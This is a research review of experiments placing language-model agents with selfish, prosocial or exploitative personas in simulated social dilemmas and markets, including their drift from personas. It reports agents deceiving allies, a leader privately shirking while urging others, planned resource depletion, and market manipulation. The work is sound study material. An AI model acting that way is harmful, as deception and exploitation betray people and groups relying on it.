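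The average cooperation rates from the fingerprint test do not predict these figures well. If every agent contributed at the average rate for its model and persona, half the group would contribute when prosocial agents made up 39% of the group for GPT, 52% for Claude and 58% for Gemini. This correctly ranks Gemini last but reverses the order of GPT and Claude. How a strategy responds to events during the game evidently matters as much as its average cooperation rate.

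Many of the collective-risk strategies, including prosocial ones, contribute after too few opponents did and hold back after enough did, which is the opposite of what a conditional cooperator does. This makes sense for the group, but it can fail when all agents react at the same time. If ten agents all contribute in the first round and then follow the rule "contribute only if fewer than five others did", they alternate between ten contributors and none. Their efficiency averages 0.47, although contributions from any five of them would have secured the maximum. Willis and colleagues describe reaching the best outcome as a very challenging coordination problem for agents that cannot communicate.

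For all three models, welfare in groups with a selfish majority falls faster when the group is larger. This may be because larger groups are less likely to reach the threshold by luck. If each agent independently has a 30% chance of contributing, a group of four gets the two contributors it needs in 35% of rounds, while a group of 64 gets the 32 it needs in fewer than one in a thousand. With a 70% chance, the group of four succeeds 92% of the time and the group of 64 almost always. The share of agents who contribute stays closer to its expected value in larger groups, so a similar change in the selfish share produces a sharper change in the outcome.

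Contributing more than necessary also has a benefit that the efficiency score leaves out. A ten-player group with ten contributors can lose five of them before it misses the threshold, while a group with exactly five cannot lose any. The six-player games of Huynh and colleagues show the value of this margin, although they mixed models and not personas. The target was 120 units, or 20 per player. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed exactly 20. Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, for a total of 18. Five Gemini players and one such Qwen player fall just short:

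5 × 20 + 18 = 118

Groups with this composition reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, whereas groups of six Gemini players always reached it. Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed about 20.9 units on average, so five Claude players and one Qwen player would contribute about 122.5 in total. In the experiment, groups of Claude players did reach the target with a Qwen partner. Huynh and colleagues calculate that 92% of all the failed mixed groups that included Qwen would have succeeded if Qwen had contributed 2 units instead of nothing in the last round, assuming the other players' moves stayed the same.

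A group can lose more by contributing far above the target than the safety margin saves it. Groups of six Grok 4.20 players reached the target in every game, but they kept contributing long after reaching it and lost 80% of the payoff they could have had. Claude's small surplus gave much the same protection against one unreliable partner and reduced the payoff far less.

### Accelerating losses in the common-pool game

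In the common-pool game, each additional defector does more damage than the last, at least until the stock is nearly gone. If a fraction c of the players shows restraint in every round, setting the stock after regrowth equal to the stock before the harvest gives the level at which it eventually settles:

stock as a share of capacity = (3c − 2) / c²

When 90% of players show restraint, the stock settles at 86% of capacity. It settles at 63% when 80% show restraint, at 20% when 70% do, and at zero when two thirds do. The players in this calculation do not react to each other, so a steep decline in welfare does not by itself show that agents are conditional cooperators.

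With Claude and GPT, fully prosocial groups of every size achieve high welfare, but groups with a selfish majority do worse as they grow. Claude's selfish strategies seem to limit harvesting mainly after the stock has run low, when the group has already lost much of its potential harvest.

Gemini's results depend most heavily on group size. Its four-player groups do well at every composition, but in groups of 64, even all-prosocial groups reach an efficiency of only about 0.5. The stock's path depends only on the fraction of players who show restraint, so the rules of the game cannot explain this difference. The cause must be how the strategies behave in larger groups, or the greater influence of chance in small ones.

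One possible cause is that agents hold back only while everyone else does. If each agent independently has a 95% chance of holding back, all four members of a small group do so 81% of the time, but all 64 members of a large group do so only 4% of the time. This could be only part of the explanation, since the models' common-pool strategies seem to respond mainly to the size of the stock. Whatever the cause, good results in a four-player test don't guarantee good results in a larger group, even one with no selfish agents.

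### Public goods groups that decide round by round

The agents in the sweep follow programs written before the game. Agents that query the model every round might respond differently to the same composition, but few public goods experiments mix personas in groups of more than two.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, ran three-player public goods games using FAIRGAME, a program that runs language models through standard games. They gave agents a "cooperative" or "selfish" personality, corresponding to prosocial and selfish personas. FAIRGAME can assign each player a different personality, but the public goods results compare only a cooperative condition with a selfish one, and the study reports an explicitly mixed pairing only for its two-player prisoner's dilemma. The public goods results therefore provide evidence about groups that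 are all cooperative or all selfish, but not about mixed groups.

At the selfish end, cooperation almost vanished. Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed in about 2% of cases, Mistral Large in about 1% and GPT-4o never. These results resemble those of GPT's all-selfish groups in the sweep and differ sharply from Gemini's. At the cooperative end, some agents kept contributing while others defected, even late in the game. Contributions were up to 29 percentage points higher with English prompts than with Vietnamese ones. On the straight-line baseline, a gap of 29 points equals the effect of replacing about three contributors in ten with defectors.

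Part of the shortfall may come from the instructions. The English prompt included the line "Your goal is to maximize your personal payoff" for every agent, whatever its personality, so a cooperative agent's persona conflicted with its stated goal. Cooperation also rose with the multiplier. In a three-player group, an agent that contributes 10 units loses a net 6.3 units when the multiplier is 1.1, but only 0.3 when it is 2.9. A selfish agent gains little by defecting at the higher multiplier, so the same selfish share may not have the same effect in both cases.

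Long and Teplica paired agents with every combination of collective, neutral and selfish prompts, but with two players the selfish share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In their four-player games, they gave all players the same prompt because they thought different prompts would make the agents' play hard to explain. That is a reasonable precaution, but it excludes the mixed groups that could reveal a tipping point.

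In a related experiment, *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* varied the number of unconditional contributors instead. These "anchor" agents were scripted to contribute everything they had in every round, and they played alongside language-model agents without personas. In groups without anchors, the language-model agents typically began by contributing about 55% of their wealth, and the estimated share fell by about 3 percentage points per round. One anchor almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a slight rise. These estimates exclude the anchors' own contributions, so the change came from the other agents. In Granovetter's terms, the anchors have a threshold of zero, and because they cannot drop out, they limit how far a chain reaction can go.

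Conditional cooperation also requires information about what others did. In the same experiment, showing agents each player's contribution instead of only the group average slowed the decline about as much as one scripted contributor did. By contrast, *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) found that welfare in its public goods game was highest when agents had no information about others' choices and fell as they received more. Those agents mainly copied low contributions. The two results are compatible if information spreads whatever behaviour is already common, although the experiments differed in other ways too. In a public goods game with a threshold, the 2026 study found that information spread free-riding but also helped agents coordinate to reach the threshold.

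*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* describes a mixed group of five agents whose social value orientations ranged from −15 degrees, the least prosocial, to 60 degrees. They played Port of Mars, a game in which a settlement survives only if its members invest enough in its upkeep. Settlements failed when the most prosocial players invested less, which suggests that the group relied on a few members' investments. The study used the same five orientations throughout, so it cannot show how many highly prosocial members a settlement needs.

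## Mixed populations when resources can run out

A group that stops contributing to a public good can start again in the next round, but it cannot resume fishing once it has emptied a lake. If members must eat to survive, the group can also fail by fishing so little that someone starves while the lake is still full. In the composition sweep's common-pool game, the stock could collapse, but players did not need a minimum harvest to survive. Gupta and colleagues added that requirement, so both selfish and prosocial personas can endanger the group.

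### Fishing too much and fishing too little

Ten villagers share a lake that holds at most K = 300 fish. Each round, villager i chooses a fishing effort eᵢ between 0 and 1 and catches

hᵢ = α·eᵢ·R

where R is the current stock and α is a fixed fishing efficiency. The same effort therefore yields less as the lake empties. The fish that remain, R⁺, then reproduce:

next stock = R⁺ + r·R⁺·(1 − R⁺/K)

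The growth rate r is 0.2 in a "harsh" environment and 0.6 in a "rich" one. Growth is fastest when the lake is half full, because a nearly empty lake has few fish to breed and a nearly full one has little room for more. With 150 fish left after the catch, the lake gains 15 fish a round in the harsh environment and 45 in the rich one, so each villager can sustainably catch 1.5 or 4.5 fish a round.

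Overfishing is slow to repair. A lake with only 30 fish needs 12 rounds without any fishing to get back above 150 in the harsh environment, and 5 in the rich one. Meanwhile each villager has to eat a fixed number of fish per round. Any surplus goes into its reserve, and any shortfall comes out of it:

new reserve = old reserve + catch − food − cost of punishing others − penalties received

A villager starves when its reserve falls below zero. Too much restraint in fishing can also cause starvation. In the rich environment, a group that always leaves 270 fish in the lake can catch only about 16 a round, compared with 45 if it leaves 150.

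A run ends when the stock falls below a minimum level or the first villager starves, and the main measure is how many rounds the group lasts. Unlike welfare efficiency, this measure can depend on a single member. A mixed group can fail because one cautious villager catches too little, even if the other nine have plenty.

### What the villagers know

Gupta and colleagues tell each agent in the prompt that it is a villager, how many fish it must eat, and that it dies if its payoff becomes negative. They do not give it the growth formula or a payoff table. The agent can observe other villagers' fishing effort and total payoffs, but has to work out the consequences of fishing from experience. The researchers left out the payoff table because a model might recognise a standard game from its training data and repeat a known strategy.

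After choosing its effort, each agent can fine another villager. It then rewrites its personal strategy, proposes a policy for the whole village, and votes on the proposals. The winning policy appears word for word in everyone's prompts in the next round. Villagers can ignore this policy, and the agents themselves judge who has broken it.

The rule-based agents in the benchmark follow numerical settings instead of text. Altruistic ones start with a fishing effort between 0.2 and 0.5, and selfish ones start between 0.7 and 1. They also use payoff-biased imitation, where an agent tends to copy the strategy of another agent that has earned more. The language models read about their neighbours' results and decide whether to change, without a copying rule.

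### Mixed groups of rule-based agents and language models

Gupta and colleagues ran the rule-based version 100 times for each composition. In the harsh environment, groups of altruists lasted longest. In the rich one, groups with half of each type lasted longest, and selfish groups outlasted altruistic ones, which sometimes caught too little to eat. The researchers attribute the mixed groups' success to their wider initial range of behaviour, which gives agents more to imitate, so they reach a good level of fishing sooner.

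The study is inconsistent about punishment, which makes this harder to interpret. The text describes altruists as more willing to punish, but the table of settings gives them at most a 10% chance of punishing a violation, compared with 40% to 50% for selfish agents. The types therefore differ in both how they fish and how they enforce rules, and either difference could have helped the mixed groups.

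The researchers then tested seven language models with the same three compositions, running each condition ten times for up to 50 rounds. In the harsh environment, the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) followed the rule-based pattern and survived longer with altruistic personas. Groups of smaller models overfished at the start and collapsed early whatever their personas.

In the rich environment, groups with mixed personas did not consistently do best. Smaller models often lasted longest with selfish personas, and their altruistic groups sometimes starved. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups typically lasted about 30 rounds regardless of composition. DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit, especially when every agent started selfish.

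Examples of the villages' policies suggest why DeepSeek-R1 did better. Both its agents and GPT-4o's began by proposing that everyone fish at full effort, which they described as sustainable. DeepSeek-R1's policy had cut the target to 0.6 by round 10, but GPT-4o's did not reach that level until round 30. Later, DeepSeek-R1's agents cautiously raised the target to between 0.6 and 0.65 and proposed that villagers with more should support those close to starving.

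Gupta and colleagues suggest that mixed groups lost their advantage because language models do not copy strategies directly, so their behaviour stays closer to where it started. If so, the starting personas should have made a large difference. But by the end of the runs, the agents' stated norms differed much more between models than between altruistic and selfish starts. It seems at least as likely that each model's own tendencies outweighed its one-sentence persona.

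### How much composition explains

An analysis of variance divides the differences in survival time among their possible sources. Gupta and colleagues report the first three rows below, and the last row is what remains:

| Source of variation | Harsh environment | Rich environment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6% | 28% |
| Composition | 2%, not significant | 2% |
| Interaction of model and composition | 11% | 4%, not significant |
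| Differences between runs of the same condition | 81% | 66% |

In the rich environment, the choice of model explains about 14 times as much of the variance as composition does. In the harsh environment, composition has no significant effect when averaged over the models, but its effect differs significantly between models. Altruistic starts helped the larger models but not the smaller ones.

Most of the variation comes from neither the model nor the mix of personas. Repeated runs with the same model and personas often ended very differently, and ten runs are too few to average this out reliably. The 50-round limit also hides some differences, because a group that would have lasted 60 rounds gets the same score as one that would have lasted indefinitely. The small share of variation due to composition is therefore specific to this design, which compared only three compositions and let agents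 rewrite their strategies every round.

### Voting without imitation

To find out what kept groups alive, Gupta and colleagues ran the simulation without social learning (which lets agents imitate higher earners), without the vote on a shared policy, and without either. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. The averages below cover all three models, all three compositions and both environments. Gupta and colleagues do not report the average for the full version, but it follows from the other averages.

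| What agents could use | Average survival in rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Social learning only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23.0 |

Voting helped, but adding social learning to it seems to have shortened survival on average. The difference was clearest for selfish groups. With voting alone, selfish groups survived for 38.2 rounds, while mixed and altruistic groups averaged about 21.5. Gupta and colleagues suggest that selfish agents who can see one another's results may imitate whoever is doing best in the short term, which makes fishing more erratic. Selfish groups may also have survived longer with voting alone because they catch enough to build up a reserve, while the shared policy stops them from emptying the lake.

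The benefit depended heavily on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with an average of 32.3 for the other two models. The selfish groups' 38 rounds therefore don't generalize to all language models that can vote on rules. Still, a group of only selfish personas can manage a scarce resource for a long time under some conditions.

### Changing the values of a community

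Three compositions are too few to locate a tipping point. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, used five levels in a simulation called CIVA, where resources are scarce from the start. The standard version has 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o. Each needs about one unit of resources a day and begins with roughly eight. They earn more by working in three factories, which can produce at most 25 units a day between them. A factory with n workers runs at this fraction of its capacity and divides its output equally among them:

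1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

If the factories were the same size and the workers spread out evenly, each factory would run at about 67% of capacity. Each resident would get 0.67 units a day, too little to live on. If the residents merged all the factories into one, each resident would get almost exactly one unit. Residents can propose such mergers, give away resources, spend them to add a new resident, or attack someone. A successful attack permanently removes the victim and gives the attacker everything the victim owned.

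The personas come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values. For each value, one prompt tells a resident to embrace it and another tells a resident to reject it. A resident that rejects benevolence is selfish, because it is indifferent to others' needs and focuses on its own advantage. A resident that embraces power has a somewhat different aim, which is to control people and resources.

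Residents given no instruction already lean prosocial. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6, GPT-4o scored 5.5 for benevolence by default, 5.9 when told to value it, and 1.2 when told to reject it, so the instruction to reject benevolence changed the score much more. One record from a community without benevolence shows how a resident could exploit a partner's trust. The resident gave its partner a unit of resources to strengthen their alliance, and later attacked that partner with the message "Sorry, it's just business."

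Zhang and colleagues gave an instruction to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of residents and measured the average population over the run, relative to its starting size. This average changed abruptly when about 25% of residents rejected benevolence, and when about 75% valued power. Some other changes were more gradual.

These percentages are much less precise than they look, because the levels tested were 25 points apart and each had only three runs. A sudden change near 25% could have begun well before or after that point. The main text reports the benevolence shift at about 25%, but the appendix reports it near 50% and gives the starting population as 15 residents rather than 25. The appendix also describes outcomes under power as already close to zero at about 50%.

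The share of residents who received the instruction may not have matched the stated percentage either, because that percentage was the probability that a resident received it. If the simulation drew separately for each of 15 residents, then at a setting of 25%, two or fewer would receive the instruction in almost a quarter of runs, and six or more would in about 15%. With three runs per setting, an unusual draw could noticeably change the average.

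Tests with a Mistral model produced curves of a similar shape, which makes the general pattern more credible than the exact percentages. Zhang and colleagues warn that the thresholds depend on the model. They designed CIVA as a stress test in which residents need one another to survive, so benevolence probably matters more there than in a community with plenty of resources.

### How much loss a community can survive

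A population can have a tipping point even when its mix of values stays the same. To look for one, Zhang and colleagues started communities with 3 to 33 residents and calculated the average change in population at each size. An equilibrium is a size at which the average change is zero.

They found two equilibria. The higher one is stable, meaning that a community slightly above or below it tends to return to it. The lower one is unstable. A community above it tends to grow back towards the stable level, while one below it tends to shrink further. The distance between the two is therefore a rough measure of how many residents a community can lose and still recover. In the altered communities, half the residents received the instruction:

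| Instruction given to half the residents | Distance between equilibria, in residents |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 19.0 |
| Reject benevolence | 5.4 |
| Reject power | 11.2 |
| Reject tradition | 21.4 |

Starting from the stable level, a baseline community could lose about 19 residents before it was likely to collapse. A community in which half the residents rejected benevolence was likely to collapse after losing six. Two communities of the same size could therefore look equally healthy even though one was much closer to collapse.

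Telling residents to reject power harmed communities, which is surprising because the instruction emphasizes equality, fairness and mutual respect. Records of the simulation suggest that residents opposed hierarchy so strongly that they had little incentive to expand. The population grew too little to make up for its losses. Encouraging power also harmed communities by reducing cooperation and communication, although output per resident rose. Rejecting tradition made communities slightly more resilient, apparently because residents were more willing to accept newcomers and try new arrangements.

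An instruction that sounds good for the group can harm it if survival depends on producing more, as with the villagers who starved because they fished too little. But the equilibria are estimates from simulated populations, and Zhang and colleagues present them as a description of the runs, not as a mathematical proof.

### When the group depends on its most generous members

Port of Mars, the game about a settlement that needs constant upkeep, makes neglect harder to repair in another way. The settlement starts with 100 points of health and loses 25 each round. Five players each receive ten units of time per round, which they can spend on repairs, at one point of health per unit, or on earning points for themselves. If health reaches zero, everyone loses. Over nine rounds, ordinary wear removes 225 points, so the group has to restore at least 126, or about 2.8 units of time per player per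 round.

Random events such as crop failures can do further damage. One event normally occurs each round, but there are two when health falls below 65 and three when it falls below 35. Making fewer repairs early therefore exposes the settlement to more events later. Players can also use "dirty" cards, which earn them points but reduce the settlement's health.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, the players ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash and had social value orientations between −15 and 60 degrees. The least prosocial player spent about three units a round on repairs, used dirty cards in 60% of the cases where it could, and finished with an average of about 10 points. The most prosocial player did the most to keep the settlement alive, spending about seven units a round on repairs and using dirty cards in 20% of the cases where it could, but it gained the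 least, finishing with an average of about 4 points.

These mixed groups survived in 81% of games. Without the planning meeting at the start of each round, they spent less on repairs and survived in 71%. However, a single call to the model wrote each meeting's whole conversation with every player's orientation in view, so separate agents negotiating with each other might gain more or less from talking.

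Further experiments included players with orientations as low as −30 degrees. These groups spent less on repairs and often had lower average scores, probably because more settlements collapsed and left everyone with nothing. Beyond some point, a more selfish group can therefore earn less even by the selfish players' own standard.

Settlements survived less often when the designated leader was more prosocial. The study suggests that a self-interested leader could persuade others to contribute to repairs while contributing little itself, whereas a prosocial leader was already contributing almost as much as it could. In one game, a leader with an orientation of −15 degrees told the others that the settlement's health came first, but privately planned to contribute a minimal amount.

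The reported results imply that groups survived in about 83% of games when everyone knew who the leader was, and in about 67% when only the leader or only the other players knew. Groups with no leader survived in 81% of games, almost as often as groups with an openly announced leader.

### One agent that sets out to exploit the rest

A selfish persona is an instruction to put one's own payoff first. An agent following it may still protect a resource it will need later. Other experiments use agents instructed to deceive or threaten others or to deplete the shared resource. Their results show how well a group withstands deliberate exploitation, but are weak evidence of how ordinary selfishness affects it.

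In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) studied such agents in GovSim, a simulation in which four agents discuss a shared resource and then harvest from it for up to 12 rounds. One of the four followed a detailed plan for one of six uncooperative behaviours: greed, deception, threats, punishment, grabbing resources first, or panic buying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five plans before each game, discarded any that did not fit the rules, and chose the one with the highest score. It revised the plan after every round in response to what the other agents had said and done.

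The table gives the average number of rounds that the resource lasted. The last column averages over the uncooperative behaviours.

| Model | Four cooperative agents | One of the four uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarise this as perfect stability among cooperative agents and rapid collapse with an uncooperative one. Only the two GPT models showed that stability. Mistral 7B groups exhausted the resource in the first round even without an exploiter, so we can learn almost nothing from their result about the effect of composition.

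The kind of behaviour also made a large difference. Greedy agents and those that grabbed resources first caused the fastest collapses. Deceptive agents caused damage more slowly. Punishing agents caused the least damage because they kept to the limit until another agent broke it.

The greedy agent's instructions went beyond self-interest. Its prompt told it to ignore sustainability, and one of its stated goals was to deplete the area as quickly as possible. In one plan, the agent predicted that it would collect 145 units by taking as much as it could every round until the resource ran out, compared with the 120 units that each GPT agent collected in a fully cooperative game. But the greedy strategy usually destroyed the resource too early to yield that much, so an agent that cared only about its total payoff would have done better to show some restraint.

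The elaborate planning accounts for part of the damage. Kulshreshtha and colleagues combine survival, earnings, equality and overuse into a health score, where 100 is best. Groups scored about 51 when the uncooperative agent used a single unchecked plan, and about 16 when it used the full process of selection and revision. A one-sentence selfish persona might do less harm than either. The experiment tested only one ratio, one uncooperative agent in four, so it cannot show how many uncooperative agents a larger group could tolerate.

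### Harmful agents in larger societies

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied both the share of harmful agents and the size of the society. It simulates a financial market in which 100 to 2,000 traders exchange messages over a social network for 30 days. In the main scenario, the harmful agents promote an asset to push up its price and then sell. The ordinary traders can also be self-interested, since they manage their own portfolios and some follow aggressive strategies, but they do not try to manipulate the market.

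The resource that can run out is liquidity, the market's capacity to absorb trades without large price changes. The society collapses if harmful messages spread widely and, at the same time, prices become severely distorted or liquidity comes under severe stress. At every size, collapse was rare when there were few harmful agents and then became common over a narrow range. The table shows where its probability reached 50%:

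| Number of traders | Harmful share | Harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | about 5 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 |

Larger societies failed at a lower share of harmful agents, but the number of harmful agents needed was higher. According to the fitted curve, doubling the number of traders raises that number by about 71%. A fixed number of manipulators did less damage in a larger society.

The threshold depended strongly on the structure of the network. Doubling the average number of connections per trader lowered it by 1.7 percentage points, roughly half its usual level at the two sizes tested. Making traders more inclined to follow what others told them barely changed it. When harmful messages could not travel beyond their first recipients, the probability of collapse never reached 50% in the range tested.

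These thresholds are weak evidence about how language models respond to personas. Language models controlled at most five to ten agents in each society, and simple rules controlled the rest. When Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues removed the language models, the threshold still fell as the society grew, from 4.75% with 100 traders to 3% with 1,000. The main finding is therefore about how manipulation spreads through a network and a market.

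The share of harmful agents needed to make collapse likely also depended on the type of manipulation. It was between 0.3% and 1% when agents with large audiences promoted assets they planned to sell, and between 10% and 15% when agents placed large orders and quickly cancelled them to mislead other traders. When agents traded with themselves to create the appearance of demand, the market did not collapse even at 12%, the highest share tested. The definition of collapse differs between some of these scenarios, so the figures can't be strictly ranked, but a share that is safe for one kind of harmful agent may not be safe for another.

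## Whether agents keep to their persona when others behave differently

A prosocial agent that stops contributing among selfish partners may still be keeping to its persona if it is a conditional cooperator, which contributes only when enough others do. But it could also have changed its tactics, changed its values, or lost track of its instructions. Average contributions are not enough to identify the cause, because they could fall in the same way in each case.

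### Four explanations for falling cooperation

An agent with a conditional strategy keeps the same rule even when its actions change in response to others. All the strategies in the study by Willis and colleagues work this way, because they are code written before the game, so their instructions and goals stay fixed during play.

An agent that responds tactically keeps its goal but recalculates how to reach it. It might defect because the game is about to end or because nobody can see its move.

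A lasting change of values would persist when the agent meets new partners or plays other games. Playing a game does not alter the model itself, so any such change has to be in the text that the agent carries forward, such as the history of play or a summary it has written, and deleting that text removes the change.

An agent can also drift from its persona as its context grows, and this could happen even if all its partners cooperated.

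The table shows how the agent's cooperation should respond to three tests if each explanation were the whole story:

| Explanation | Partners start cooperating again | Incentives change, history stays the same | The prompt repeats the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional strategy | Recovers | Little change | Little change |
| Tactical response | Recovers if cooperation now pays | Changes | Little change |
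| Changed values | Stays low | Stays low | Recovers partly at most |
| Lost persona | Depends on the model's default behaviour | Depends on the model's default behaviour | Recovers |

### Losing a persona, or never adopting it

Models lose track of their personas in long conversations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2024 work in which models drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds. One proposed cause is that the instruction influences the model less as the conversation grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes that the eight-round result came from LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model, talking to itself.

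Drift depends on the kind of conversation as well as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models moved only slightly from their default assistant character in conversations about coding and writing, and moved furthest in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Agents probably drift less from their personas in a ten-round game where each move adds one letter to the history than in ten rounds of discussion.

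Researchers can test for this loss without disturbing the game. *SPASM* (2026) describes a method that uses a separate call to the model before each turn, with the same persona and history, to answer fixed questions about the persona. The answers never enter the conversation. If an agent defects while the separate call still describes the persona correctly, the agent has probably not forgotten it, although a correct description does not prove that the persona guides the agent's moves.

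An agent may also never adopt its persona, which is a different problem from adopting it and later losing it. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) measured the two problems separately in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*. They built about 1,200 personas from real answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Pairs of agents then discussed topics such as the retirement age, and each agent carried a summary of its past conversations into the next one. Another language model judged which values the agents expressed.

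| Model | Expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations | Drifted over all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

Most failures to keep to the persona were present from the start. In a smaller test with 82 agents, Atif and colleagues removed the personas' demographic details and kept only the assigned values, and the share of GPT-4o agents that expressed those values rose to 71%. Biographical detail seems to interfere with the instruction about values, which may help explain why the self-interested characters in the life stories of Leon and colleagues cooperated so often.

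The drift figures are probably too low. Atif and colleagues compared an agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, so a late change would partly average out. The agents also lost nothing by keeping their values, whereas a prosocial agent in a social dilemma loses points to every defector it meets.

### Cooperative agents in a self-interested group

Jung and colleagues tested personas in groups of five agents, where none, two or all had the Resilient Cooperator persona. In each episode, every pair played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each round, players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and its partner earned nothing. Agents saw the current match and an anonymous record of earlier episodes, but never learned who their partner was, so they could not retaliate against a particular partner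 in a later match.

The experiment used three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and two ordinary instruction-tuned models, which answered with only a short justification. All five were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the results may not hold for leading models.

With two resilient cooperators in the group, the agents without a persona cooperated 9 percentage points more if they ran on reasoning models, but 10 points less if they ran on instruction-tuned models. The results for each model suggest why. The first column of figures comes from a separate test in which the models played against generous or exploitative scripted partners. All figures are differences in percentage points.

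| Model | Cooperation with generous partners minus exploitative ones | Agents without a persona: two resilient cooperators minus none | Resilient cooperators: mixed group minus all-cooperator group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +53 | +14.2 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | +33 | +11.8 | −19.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | +2 | +0.9 | −12.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B (instruction-tuned) | +7 | −8.9 | −23.5 |
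| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | −12 | −11.5 | −5.7 |

Qwen and DeepSeek responded most strongly to a generous partner and also showed the largest positive spillover. Olmo hardly distinguished between partners and showed little spillover. Llama cooperated less with generous partners and less in groups with resilient cooperators. Every model except Gemma therefore responded to groups much as it responded to individual partners. Five models are too few to settle the matter, but the spillover looks like ordinary conditional cooperation rather than a change in what the agents value.

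The spillover may not have reached matches between two agents without a persona. In the mixed group, each of these agents played half its matches against resilient cooperators. Qwen's whole 14-point rise could have come from those matches if it cooperated about 28 points more in them and no more than before in the others. Separate cooperation rates for each type of partner would show whether cooperation also rose in the other matches.

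The last column is the most relevant to whether agents keep their persona. In all five models, resilient cooperators cooperated less in the mixed group than in the all-cooperator group. Their persona discourages retaliation but allows it briefly, and only one of an agent's four partners had that persona in the mixed group, compared with all four in the all-cooperator group. Some decline is therefore expected even from agents that follow the persona. An agent that defects only in retaliation never defects first, so counting how often resilient cooperators defected first would show whether they departed from their instructions.

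Some of the defection by agents without a persona was tactical. In its written reasoning, Qwen sometimes let p stand for the probability that its partner would cooperate, and compared the expected points from each move:

cooperate: 3p

defect: 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1

The calculation always favors defection because it leaves out how a move affects the partner's later choices. Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. With the reminder, Qwen agents in the mixed group cooperated more and defected later, while Llama agents changed little. The payoffs and personas were the same, so the Qwen agents seem to have changed their calculation rather than their aim. They may also have inferred from the reminder which answer the researchers wanted.

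### Resilient cooperators among people

The idea of a resilient cooperator comes from an experiment with people. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays, with a new random partner for each game. At first, players defected slightly earlier each day. In this pattern, known as unravelling, players who expect defection in the last round defect in the round before, and so on backwards. The unravelling stopped after about a week.

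Mao and colleagues attribute this to 36 players, almost 40% of the total, who kept cooperating for as long as their partner did. Nobody defected in about 16% of games, which is how often two such players would meet by chance (0.4 × 0.4). These 36 players earned less than the others from the second day onwards, but they kept playing the same way.

The resilient cooperators in Mao and colleagues' study chose their own strategy, while Jung and colleagues assigned it to theirs. Jung and colleagues also compared groups with and without resilient cooperators. Mao and colleagues had no comparison group without them, and their conclusion that such a minority can permanently stop cooperation from unravelling rests on a model of how players learn.

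The persona is also more forgiving than a strategy of cooperating only while the partner does. Suppose a resilient cooperator answers a defection with one round of defection and then cooperates again, whatever its partner has done in the meantime. A partner that always defects gets 5 points and 1 point in alternate rounds, or 30 points over ten rounds, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation. If the cooperator instead stopped cooperating for good after the first defection, the same partner would get only 14.

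In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) call a strategy a "partner" if it never defects first and makes full cooperation the other player's most profitable reply. The resilient cooperator persona only just meets this definition if it always retaliates for one round. If it overlooks some defections, as its prompt suggests, constant defection is more profitable than cooperation. The instruction-tuned models may have cooperated less alongside resilient cooperators for this reason. But such calculated exploitation would be odd for Llama, which was 28 points more likely to cooperate after a scripted partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

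### After the cooperative partners leave

If playing with cooperative agents changes an agent's values, the effect should last after those agents leave. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* tested this in 108 ten-round games, using the groups of ten with zero, one or two scripted contributors. The other players ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 and had no persona, so the experiment tests spillover rather than whether agents keep to an assigned persona.

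For DeepSeek-V3, the reference model, the share that agents contributed fell by an estimated 0.031 a round without scripted contributors and 0.002 with one, but rose by 0.012 with two. The adjustments for the other models imply that, without scripted contributors, the share fell faster for GPT-4.1, by 0.045 a round, but rose by 0.013 for Gemini.

To find out why the agents contributed more, the researchers also had them predict the other players' average contribution each round. They then split each agent's behaviour into three parts:

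contribution = reality + belief error + strategic deviation

Reality is the average contribution of the other nine players. Belief error is the agent's prediction minus that average, and strategic deviation is the agent's contribution minus its prediction. If the others contribute 60% on average, and an agent predicts 50% and contributes 40%, the parts are 60, −10 and −10.

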